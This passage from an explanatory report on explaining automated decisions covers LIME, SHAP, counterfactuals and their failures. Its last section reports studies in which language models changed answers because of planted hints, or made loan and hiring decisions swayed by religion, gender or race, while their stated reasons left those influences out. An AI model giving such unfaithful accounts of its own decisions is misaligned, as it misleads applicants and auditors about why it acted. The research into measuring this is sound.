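D is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. A variant at a distance of σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets only 0.02. The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for up to *K* words and to infinity beyond that, which caps the explanation at *K* words. Finding the best *K* words exactly would take too long, so LIME picks them with a standard approximation and then calculates their weights.

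Explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variants of the input. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes on 2016 hardware.

Ribeiro and colleagues' best example is a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of posts it had not seen in training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The test posts came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure could not reveal the problem. A developer who sees such an explanation knows that the classifier will fail on posts from elsewhere and what to fix.

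LIME's vocabulary limits what it can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No combination of patches explains that label, because the tone covers the whole picture. A weighted sum also won't fit well if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. LIME can detect a poor fit by measuring how well g matches f on the variants, and it can report that figure with the explanation.

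The width of the neighbourhood is harder to choose. In the earlier additive model, the income curve climbs steeply up to 50,000 euros and then flattens. For an applicant on 40,000, a narrow neighbourhood gives income a large weight, while a wide one gives it a smaller weight because it includes many incomes on the flat part. Both weights describe the model fairly over different ranges, but the applicant sees only one of them. Wachter and colleagues say that local models in general involve a three-way trade-off between how closely they fit, how easy they are to understand and how large a region they cover.

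LIME can show which components mattered most to an output by making small changes to the case. Its explanation may not hold for other cases, or for large changes to the same one. If an applicant needs another 20,000 euros of income, for example, that change may be too large for the explanation to hold.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Many methods explain an output as a starting value plus one number for each input. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all have this form. They then asked which set of numbers is the right one, and proposed three conditions:

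- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the attributions add up exactly to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** an input that is absent from the case gets an attribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

Only one set of numbers, the Shapley values, meets all three. They come from game theory, where they are used to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who earned it. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP.

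The attribution φ of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs, including the empty one. |S| is the number of inputs in the subset, and n is the total number of inputs. v(S) is the model's expected output when we know only a person's inputs in S, so the last bracket is the change when we also learn input *i*. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before *i*.

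SHAP reveals the applicant's entries one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected output. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each entry. The lender's three inputs can come in six orders, with income first in two, second in two and last in two.

The lender's average applicant earns 50,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 20 per cent and has spent five years at the same address. That gives a score of 0.2 + 2.5 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.4, just above the required 2.2. The refused applicant scored 1.2. Because the score is a plain weighted sum, each entry moves it by the same amount in every order, and Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the weight times the distance from the average, if the inputs are independent of one another:

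- income: 0.05 × (40 − 50) = −0.5
- debt ratio: −0.04 × (30 − 20) = −0.4
- years at address: 0.10 × (2 − 5) = −0.3

Together these make −1.2, which is the whole distance from 2.4 down to 1.2.

The averaging only starts to matter when the output is not a plain sum. The probability of repayment is an example, since it follows a curve. It falls from 91.7 per cent for the average applicant to 76.9 per cent for the refused one. If income comes first, it lowers the probability by 4.7 percentage points, but if it comes last, after the other two entries have already moved the applicant to a steeper part of the curve, it lowers it by 7.7. Averaged over the six orders, income accounts for 6.2 points, the debt ratio for 4.9 and the years at the address for 3.7, and these again add up to the full drop of 14.8. (This calculation fills in each unrevealed entry with its average value, a simplification.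 The full method averages the model's output over the values that real applicants have.)

The exact sum becomes impractical to compute with many inputs, because each new input doubles the number of subsets, and 30 inputs have more than a billion. SHAP therefore usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample of subsets. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression can estimate them if one drops its complexity penalty and replaces its closeness weights, which are a rule of thumb, with a particular formula. The estimates often assume that the inputs are independent of one another. This is rarely true of real applicants, and the assumption can make an attribution misdescribe the model.

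An attribution shows why this applicant scored lower than a typical one. It doesn't show why the lender refused the loan, because the calculation doesn't use the cut-off of 2.2. Since income has the largest attribution, the applicant might wrongly conclude that an average income would have been enough. An average income would have raised the score only to 1.7, and an average income and debt ratio together only to 2.1, which is still below the cut-off.

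The attributions also depend on who the applicant is compared with. If that person also earned 40,000 euros, the applicant's income would have an attribution of zero. Neither comparison is wrong, but an operator that shows customers attributions should say who it is comparing them with.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as one that changes certain variables and holds all the others constant. Their example is a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. They borrow the idea of the "closest possible world" from philosophy and look for the smallest change that would have led to the other decision.

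To find it, they search for an altered case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real case, f the model and y′ the output the person wanted. The first term is large when the model's output for the altered case is far from y′, and the second is large when the altered case is far from x. The number λ sets how much the first term counts. The program solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. This resembles training a model, except that the search adjusts the case and keeps the model's weights fixed. Starting from different random points can produce different counterfactuals.

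For distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in each input *k*, after dividing each by how much that input normally varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is how far a typical person lies from the median. Dividing by it makes differences in euros and years comparable. Adding up absolute differences rather than their squares favours changing one or two inputs a lot over changing all of them a little, so the result is easier to put into words.

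The lender's applicant is 1.0 short of the required score. Each entry could supply that alone:

| | Applicant | Average applicant | Attribution | Value that would have secured the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | 40 | 50 | −0.5 | 60 |
| Debt ratio (per cent) | 30 | 20 | −0.4 | 5 |
| Years at address | 2 | 5 | −0.3 | 12 |

Combinations also work, such as an income of 50,000 euros with a debt ratio of 17.5 per cent. Which change the search returns depends on the distance measure. Suppose the MAD is 10,000 euros for income, 10 percentage points for the debt ratio and three years for time at the address. The income change then has a distance of 2, the debt change 2.5 and the address change 3.3, so the search returns the income change. If incomes varied less, with a MAD of 6,000 euros, the income distance would rise to 3.3 and the search would return the debt change, even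 though the model and the applicant were the same.

Wachter and colleagues ran into this themselves. They trained their small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and asked what would have given each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. It also gave race, which the data code as 0 or 1, fractional and negative values. They fixed this by allowing race only its two real values and by switching to the measure above. The results then read naturally, for example "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score". (The LSAT is the entrance exam.)

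For the two black students among the five examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the network's prediction for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to reach the other result. Wachter and colleagues think that large-scale statistical analysis is likely to be better than individual explanations at finding systematic bias.

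The same kind of search, applied to a photograph, often finds a change that is too slight for a person to see but makes a network mislabel the image. Wachter and colleagues take this as a warning that an altered case must be possible as well as close to the original.

For a decision subject, "possible" should also mean something they can bring about. Wachter and colleagues mention that some variables cannot change and suggest offering several counterfactuals, so that at least one may be useful. Later work on this problem, called "algorithmic recourse", made feasibility a requirement by restricting the search to changes the person could make. Orphanou and colleagues mention one such tool, Lewis, which gives people who received a bad decision steps to change a future one.

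The lender's counterfactuals look less equal by this standard. Reaching 12 years at the address would take another ten, by which time the lender will surely have retrained its model. Lowering the debt ratio to 5 per cent means cutting the debt by five-sixths. The income figure is also doubtful, because it holds only if the debt ratio stays at 30 per cent. If the ratio is yearly repayments divided by income, a pay rise lowers it. With repayments unchanged at 12,000 euros a year, an income of about 54,000 euros would be enough, which is 6,000 euros below the figure in the original explanation.

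Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats variables as independent, and defended the choice. They argued that an accurate causal model of how variables such as income and debt affect one another is hard to build and hard to explain to the public. They also pointed out that decision subjects can use counterfactuals to check their data for errors. An applicant who earns 65,000 euros but is told that 60,000 would have secured the loan can tell, without a causal model, that the file contains a mistake. This defence works for contesting a decision but is much weaker for planning, where the quality of the advice depends on how changing one variable affects the others.

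A counterfactual leaves out most of the model. The applicant learns what would have changed this decision, but not how the lender weighs income in general or why it set the cut-off at 2.2. Wachter and colleagues see this brevity as an advantage, partly because it lets operators keep their trade secrets. They hoped it would overcome operators' resistance to a legal right to explanation.

### Methods in use

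Financial firms rely heavily on attributions. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81 per cent of the firms that used AI used some explanation method, and over half used three or more. Feature importance, which ranks the inputs by how much they matter to the model overall, was the most common at 72 per cent, followed by SHAP at 64 per cent. SHAP is also the most common choice in recent research on prediction from tables of data, ahead of LIME.

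These figures measure what firms use, not who sees the results. A SHAP chart that helps a data scientist check a credit model counts towards the 64 per cent even if no customer receives one.

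## When does a post-hoc explanation misdescribe the model?

A post-hoc explanation can misdescribe a model even when the model's decision is correct. Rudin argues that it must differ from the black box for some inputs, because a simple explanation that matched in every case could replace the black box. If a surrogate agrees with the model for 90 per cent of people, it is wrong about the model's decisions for the other 10 per cent, and the people affected usually can't tell which group they are in.

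Even a surrogate that closely matches a model's outputs can misdescribe the model, because it can reach those outputs from different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, the risk tool used in American courts. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a surrogate could use race to predict the scores well even if COMPAS didn't use it. Telling a defendant "you are high-risk because you are black" would then misdescribe the calculation. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" and drop the word "explanation".

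The fidelity argument works best against surrogates for a whole model and is weaker against narrower statements. "With an income of 60,000 euros and everything else unchanged, you would have received the loan" can be exactly true of a model with a million weights. Such a statement is more likely to mislead by omission. Rudin gives the example of heat maps showing which areas of a husky photograph a network relied on. The map for the label "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute", so neither shows why the network chose one label over the other.

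### Running the same method twice

SHAP usually uses a random sample of other people's data to fill in the inputs it treats as unknown, so a new sample can change its explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whom a neural network confidently classes as a bad credit risk. In one run, SHAP ranks the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the three most important inputs. In another run, with the same network and the same data about Alice, the top three are her savings, her current account and her credit history.

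Alice's case is extreme. The researchers explained each case five times, using samples of 100 people, and compared the runs. With the type of network in Alice's example, the leading input kept first place in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs on the small German dataset her example comes from. With the same type of network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs named different leading inputs in 43 per cent of comparisons. The attributions themselves changed very little, but several were so close in size that a slight change was enough to reorder them. A data scientist looking at the whole chart might not notice, but a borrower who receives only the top reason would get a different letter. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable.

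Larger samples help but take longer to process. Even with samples of 100, a single run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. A faster remedy is to replace the random sample with a few typical profiles. This made the runs much more consistent, but on the borrowers' data the top three inputs often differed from those obtained with the full dataset, so a stable explanation is not necessarily a faithful one.

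LIME has a similar weakness, and its own measure of fit may not reveal it. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports tests in which grouping numerical values into bands changed LIME's attributions, while the fit of its simple model stayed essentially constant.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

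Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. In most comparisons on news articles, fewer than one in ten of the top words held the same place in both methods' lists. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect agreement), but the correlation between two methods that score single pixels was almost zero.

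In a separate survey, practitioners saw conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they may be measuring different things. The lender's formula, which anyone can read, shows this:

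| | Weight in the formula | Attribution, compared with the average applicant | Attribution, compared with zero in every entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.05 per thousand euros | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Debt ratio | −0.04 per percentage point | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Years at address | +0.10 per year | −0.3 | +0.2 |

A method that reports slopes, meaning how fast the score changes with each input, would rank years at address first. SHAP, with the average applicant as its baseline, ranks it last. All nine figures in the table are correct, yet an applicant who sees only a list of "main factors" can't tell what the list measures.

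The last two columns differ only in the baseline, but this reverses the sign for income and for years at address. The applicant's income of 40,000 euros counts in their favour compared with no income and against them compared with the average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites the same effect in integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, where switching from a baseline of zero to one of averages can reverse the sign of most attributions. The paper treats this as correct behaviour as long as the researcher states the baseline and doesn't present the result as the only possible one.

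Even a perfect method can give different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP attributions can differ between models whose predictions agree. But in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME ranked the same input highest for 27 models of wine quality in virtually every test case, though the dataset is fairly simple. When the explanations do differ, an attribution may describe the lender's model accurately but reveal little about what makes people repay.

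### Two inputs that always match

Correlated inputs cause a deeper problem, because SHAP has to assume something about the inputs it treats as unknown. Take a model with two inputs that uses only one of them:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

In the data, x₂ always equals x₁. Both could record the same income, one as reported by an employer and the other from a tax return, in thousands of euros above or below the average. Both have a mean of 0, and both are 10 for this applicant. The model's average output is 0 and its output for this applicant is 10, so the attributions must add up to the difference, 10. One version of Shapley values attributes all 10 to x₁, and another attributes 5 to each feature.

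The interventional version sets the known inputs to the applicant's values and draws the others from the whole population, ignoring any connection between them. The conditional version draws the others only from people who share the applicant's known values. The expected outputs are then:

| Known inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 10 | 10 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 10 |
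| Both | 10 | 10 |

The versions differ only when x₂ alone is known. In the conditional version, if x₂ is 10, x₁ must be 10 too, so the expected output rises to 10. Whichever input comes first then gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each 5. In the interventional version, knowing x₂ doesn't change the expected value of x₁, so x₂ gets no credit in either order.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one, which is easier to compute. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that the interventional version is the right definition, because an attribution should show how the program's output changes when someone changes an input. Changing x₂ here does not change the output.

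Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between interventional and conditional rankings depends on the purpose. They trained a model on real loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by each method, and then replaced the inputs with their average values in ranked order. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. In a second test, they simulated patients whose response to a drug depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because it also credited genes that the model had left out in favour of correlated ones.

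An applicant who wants to know what to change therefore needs the interventional answer, (10, 0). The conditional answer can help an auditor who suspects that a model uses a proxy for ethnicity, because it can give credit to ethnicity even if ethnicity is not an input. It misdescribes the model when someone reads it as a list of what the model uses.

A weakness of the interventional version is that it calculates attributions by running the model on combinations that never occur, such as an x₁ of −3 with an x₂ of 10. The model 3x₁ − 2x₂ gives the same output as f for every real person, and its conditional attributions are still (5, 5), but its interventional attributions are (30, −20). Only the interventional version can distinguish the two models, and it does so by relying on their outputs for combinations that no real person has.

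### True counterfactuals that mislead

A counterfactual avoids these problems because anyone with access to the model can check it by running the altered case. But there are many counterfactuals for each decision. For the lender's refused applicant, any combination of changes that adds 1.0 to the score would reverse the refusal. A counterfactual that mentions only an income of 60,000 euros is true, but it may leave the applicant believing that debt didn't matter.

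Counterfactuals are also easy to over-interpret. With the lender's formula, if 60,000 euros is enough, so is 61,000, but with a random forest, an applicant who slightly exceeds the stated target could still be refused. The search also often returns a close alternative that isn't guaranteed to be the closest. Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, suggests letting decision subjects test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own, which would at least let an applicant check whether 61,000 is enough.

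### What an explanation can rule out

Several theorists have asked whether better methods can fix such problems. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites two results from 2024. Bilodeau and co-authors showed that feature attributions often fail as tests of a model's properties in general settings, and Huang and Marques-Silva identified conclusions that SHAP values seem to support but do not.

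Günther and colleagues' own result covers more methods. They start with what the recipient knows about the type of model, for example that it is a decision tree. Let F_predict be all models of that type that give this applicant this output, and F_explain those that would also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample S of other cases, there is some chance that

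F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S

In words, the explanation must rule out at least one way of treating other people that the decision alone left open.

How much an attribution reveals about the way the model treats other people depends on the type of model. Suppose the lender's applicant knows that the score is a weighted sum, that their income is 10,000 euros below average and that its attribution is −0.5. They can work out that the weight is 0.05 per 1,000 euros and apply it to anyone. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, the same attribution would tell them nothing certain about anyone else. Such a tree can isolate each person in a tiny region, so there is always another tree that gives the same explanation for this applicant but treats everyone in the sample differently from the first.

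| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, interventional | a decision tree of any depth | the depth has a known limit |
| A close counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the model is a tree whose depth has a known limit |
| The closest counterfactual | none of the types above | the search guarantees that nothing closer exists |
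| Slopes at one point | any differentiable function | the slopes are limited and change only gradually |

SHAP can be uninformative even for a generalised additive model (GAM) if the model's curves are built from trees of any depth. SHAP correctly reports how high each curve is for a given applicant, relative to that curve's average, but this one point doesn't determine the rest of the curve.

The proofs cover tabular data and assume an honest operator and exactly computed explanations, so the problem does not come from deception or sampling error. Adding a finite number of explanations of the same kind doesn't solve it. But the standard is strict, since an explanation counts only if it rules something out for certain. Someone who thinks wildly irregular models are unlikely could still learn something from an explanation that fails this standard, and Günther and colleagues leave such conclusions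 to future work. They also accept that these explanations are useful for finding bugs. For decisions about people, they advise telling the recipient something about the model's complexity along with the explanation.

### Was the decision wrong?

A refused applicant may mainly want to know whether the refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, find that counterfactuals, LIME and the related method anchors cannot establish this. In the paper, a refusal is wrong by the lender's own standards if the applicant would have repaid, or if the applicant's true chance of repaying, given the correct entries, was above the lender's cut-off.

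People usually challenge a decision by comparing the explanation with common sense. Suppose LIME gives income a negative weight, which suggests that earning more makes a loan less likely. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model must then be wrong about someone similar to the applicant. The proof holds if, in reality, a higher income never hurts, LIME's fit is good enough, and LIME varies the inputs independently and only within a small neighbourhood. Even then, the model could be right about the applicant, who earns 40,000 euros, and wrong about someone who earns 43,000.

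A counterfactual has the same limitation. If an almost identical person would have got the loan, and the two deserve the same treatment, the model got one of the cases wrong. The lender can reply that it should have refused both. Most models make some errors, so showing that one of these two decisions is wrong gives the lender little reason to reverse the refusal.

Other evidence gives the applicant a stronger case. If a false entry was used and the correct one would have led to acceptance, the lender can't defend the refusal without questioning its own model. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would expose such errors, but a counterfactual does so only if it mentions the false entry. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore show people the data used in their decisions and let them try other inputs. An applicant can also bring facts that weren't among the model's inputs.

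Disagreement among equally good models is also evidence that a decision may be wrong. Suppose the lender could have chosen any of 100 such models, and 40 of them would have accepted the applicant. If acceptance was right, 60 models are wrong, and if refusal was right, 40 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about this person. The argument requires correct data and fails if the lender has a good reason to prefer its own model.

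### When an incomplete explanation is enough

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends incomplete explanations by comparing them with the reasons people give. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, such as protecting nearby parks, rather than see scans of the councillors' brains. They can then judge whether the ban was justified. Zerilli argues that a machine that takes an official's place should normally meet the same standard.

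An explanation must be short enough to understand and match what the system does. Someone who knows the stated reasons should be able to predict the system's outputs much better than chance, and at least as well as they could predict an official's decisions from the official's reasons. Zerilli doesn't require the explanation to reproduce the internal calculation. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. That explanation leaves out nearly everything about the network, but it is enough to show that the classifier's reason is a bad one.

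This is a good answer to the claim that an explanation fails merely because it is simpler than the model. Zerilli concedes that, in Rudin's example, citing race would be somewhat misleading if the model used only age and criminal history. But the explanation would still have value if race predicted the scores accurately, because it would point to a real correlation. Zerilli also accepts that some cases need a deeper explanation, such as when a model relies on a correlation that nobody understands or when engineers have to repair a fault.

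The defence covers only explanations that pass the prediction test, and an operator cannot assume that a single run of SHAP produces one. Zerilli also relies on the machine having no hidden motives, but the operator may have some. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that developers are free to choose much of what shapes an explanation. An operator could therefore select explanations that hide bias.

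The comparison with people is also weak because a model with fixed inputs cannot consider other evidence. A professor who suspects a student of cheating can look at the student's early drafts and reconsider, as Freiesleben and colleagues note. If incomplete reasons are acceptable from officials partly because officials will listen to a reply, a machine's incomplete reasons also require a person who can listen to one.

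Zerilli and Freiesleben's group also ask different questions. A classifier that labels an animal a wolf because there is snow in the picture has a bad reason for its answer, but the animal may still be a wolf. Similarly, an applicant who learns that the lender's model relied on something irrelevant has grounds to demand a new decision, but the lender may refuse the loan again for a better reason.

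## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

An employer or lender can now ask a large language model, a neural network that generates text, to decide on an application. The model is as much a black box as any other large network, but it also produces fluent reasons when asked. This may make a separate explanation procedure such as SHAP seem unnecessary.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, which reads the application and answers "refuse". The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. When the applicant asks why, the model generates its reply in the same way, from text that now includes the application, the refusal and the question. It can use numbers it computed while reading the application, but nothing guarantees that the reply describes them. The model learned from human writing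 what reasons for a refusal usually look like, so it can cite the debt ratio whether or not the ratio affected the decision, and without further evidence its reply is only a justification.

When a language model is asked for its reasoning before its answer, it writes out steps and then computes the answer from a text that includes them. This is known as chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to produce long chains of thought, which users may never see. The steps can contribute to the answer, much as written working helps with a long sum. But *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when a model needs the written steps, they may leave out some of the information it uses.

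Researchers call a self-explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, so faithfulness means the same thing as fidelity. They can't read the true reasons from the network's weights, so most tests compare the explanation with the model's behaviour.

### Planted hints

In the best-known test, researchers change an answer by a means they control and then look for it in the explanation. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this design to a 2023 paper by Miles Turpin and co-authors, who added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Young's own version has four steps:

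1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, for example a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of these have reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used such hints on two reasoning models. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young then tested 12 models whose weights are public on 498 questions. Hints that added text to the prompt changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale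 and had almost no relation to model size.

These rates depend heavily on who or what does the counting. Young's main figures come from another language model, which judged whether the answer depended on the hint. A second classifier searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the main judge | Acknowledged, according to the second classifier |
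|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the prompt contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the reasoning influenced by the professor's opinion mentioned the professor, but the main judge often did not classify the written argument as relying on that opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and updates to the model may explain the difference. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless they also know the hints and the judging rule.

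Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user would see. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select one option, so a final answer might omit the hint only because it is brief. Either way, if the operator passes on only the final answer, the applicant may not learn of a factor that appears in the model's reasoning.

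Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, though its experiments used fairly small models. Written reasoning is always selective, and leaving out one influence doesn't make the steps the model did use false. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as fabrication, but it is less reassuring to an applicant who would have succeeded without the omitted influence.

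### The loan and the extra sentence

Arcuschin and colleagues applied the same logic to decisions about people, without planting hints. They gave seven models 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. For each task, a language model read 30 of the cases and proposed attributes that might sway a decision. The researchers then had each case rewritten in two versions, one emphasising a proposed attribute and the other removing or reversing it.

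Let D⁺ be the number of cases that succeed only in the first version, D⁻ the number that succeed only in the second, and N the number of cases. The effect of the attribute is

Δ = (D⁺ − D⁻) / N

If the two counts differ by more than chance would explain, the attribute influences decisions. The researchers then checked the reasoning in the cases where the decision changed, and classed the influence as unverbalised if the reasoning cited the attribute in at most 30 per cent of those cases. Even a remark that the attribute was irrelevant usually counted as citing it, so the test was lenient towards the models.

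Claude Sonnet 4 refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It explained the refusal by treating the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable, and the approval by saying that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation cited religion. Over all 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of responses where the decision had changed.

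The refused applicant could check the stated ratio against their own records and find it correct. Nothing in the explanation would lead them to suspect that religion had affected the decision. Letting applicants see and correct their data would not help either, because the data contain no mistake.

In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured female candidates without citing gender as a reason, and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names without citing race. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. Across the three tasks, every unstated gender effect favoured women, and every unstated racial or ethnic effect favoured the minority group. Some influences were not demographic. Two of Google's Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone, without citing tone as a reason.

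Grok 4.1 Fast cited demographic factors much more often than the other models. In university admissions it had no unverbalised influences, although demographic factors still affected its decisions. A model's decision can therefore be biased even when its explanation is candid, but an auditor would at least know which factors to check.

Rewriting an application for the test can change more than the intended attribute, and a quality check removed 42 per cent of the proposed attributes. The test can also only find influences that the first language model proposes. To measure how much it misses, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants and not to disclose this, and the test detected 85 per cent of these planted biases. An effect of a few points also means that religion or gender leaves most individual decisions unchanged, so an applicant who receives a single explanation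 can't tell whether their own decision was affected.

### Predicting the next decision

Another way to test an explanation is to check whether it helps a reader predict the model's other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

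In one study, researchers generated questions related to each explanation, had people infer the model's answers where the explanation allowed it, and measured how often those inferences matched the model's actual answers. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 80 per cent matched on yes-or-no questions. The share was no higher for explanations that people found more correct and coherent, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make the explanations more accurate.

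A reader might also have guessed many of those answers without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by having other language models predict each answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

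Suppose a reader predicts the lender's decisions correctly 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them. The explanations have raised accuracy by 9 of a possible 30 points, a gain of 30 per cent. A gain of zero would mean that the explanations don't help, and a negative figure would mean that they mislead more than they inform.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases described real people from well-known datasets, and the tasks included predicting whether an employee would leave or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. Every model's explanations helped predict its answers, removing between 11 and 37 per cent of wrong predictions. Under Zerilli's standard, someone who knows the stated reasons should be able to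 predict the system's outputs. The results are positive evidence on that standard, but even a 37 per cent reduction leaves nearly two-thirds of the wrong predictions. In the two models where the researchers measured random variation in answers, it explained less than half of the shortfall.

Most of the gain doesn't require self-knowledge. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another company or family that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations closed 35.9 per cent of the gap, and the replacements closed 31.7 per cent. Self-explanations had an advantage of between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in all five families, which suggests that models have some access to their own workings. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from what another capable model could infer from the case and the answer.

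Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. On the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the altered detail was education or occupation, but no more common than usual when it was race, sex or age. In the loan study, by contrast, models failed to cite demographic attributes that changed their decisions. The two tests measure different things, and a small, consistent preference is easy to miss in an average over thousands of predictions.

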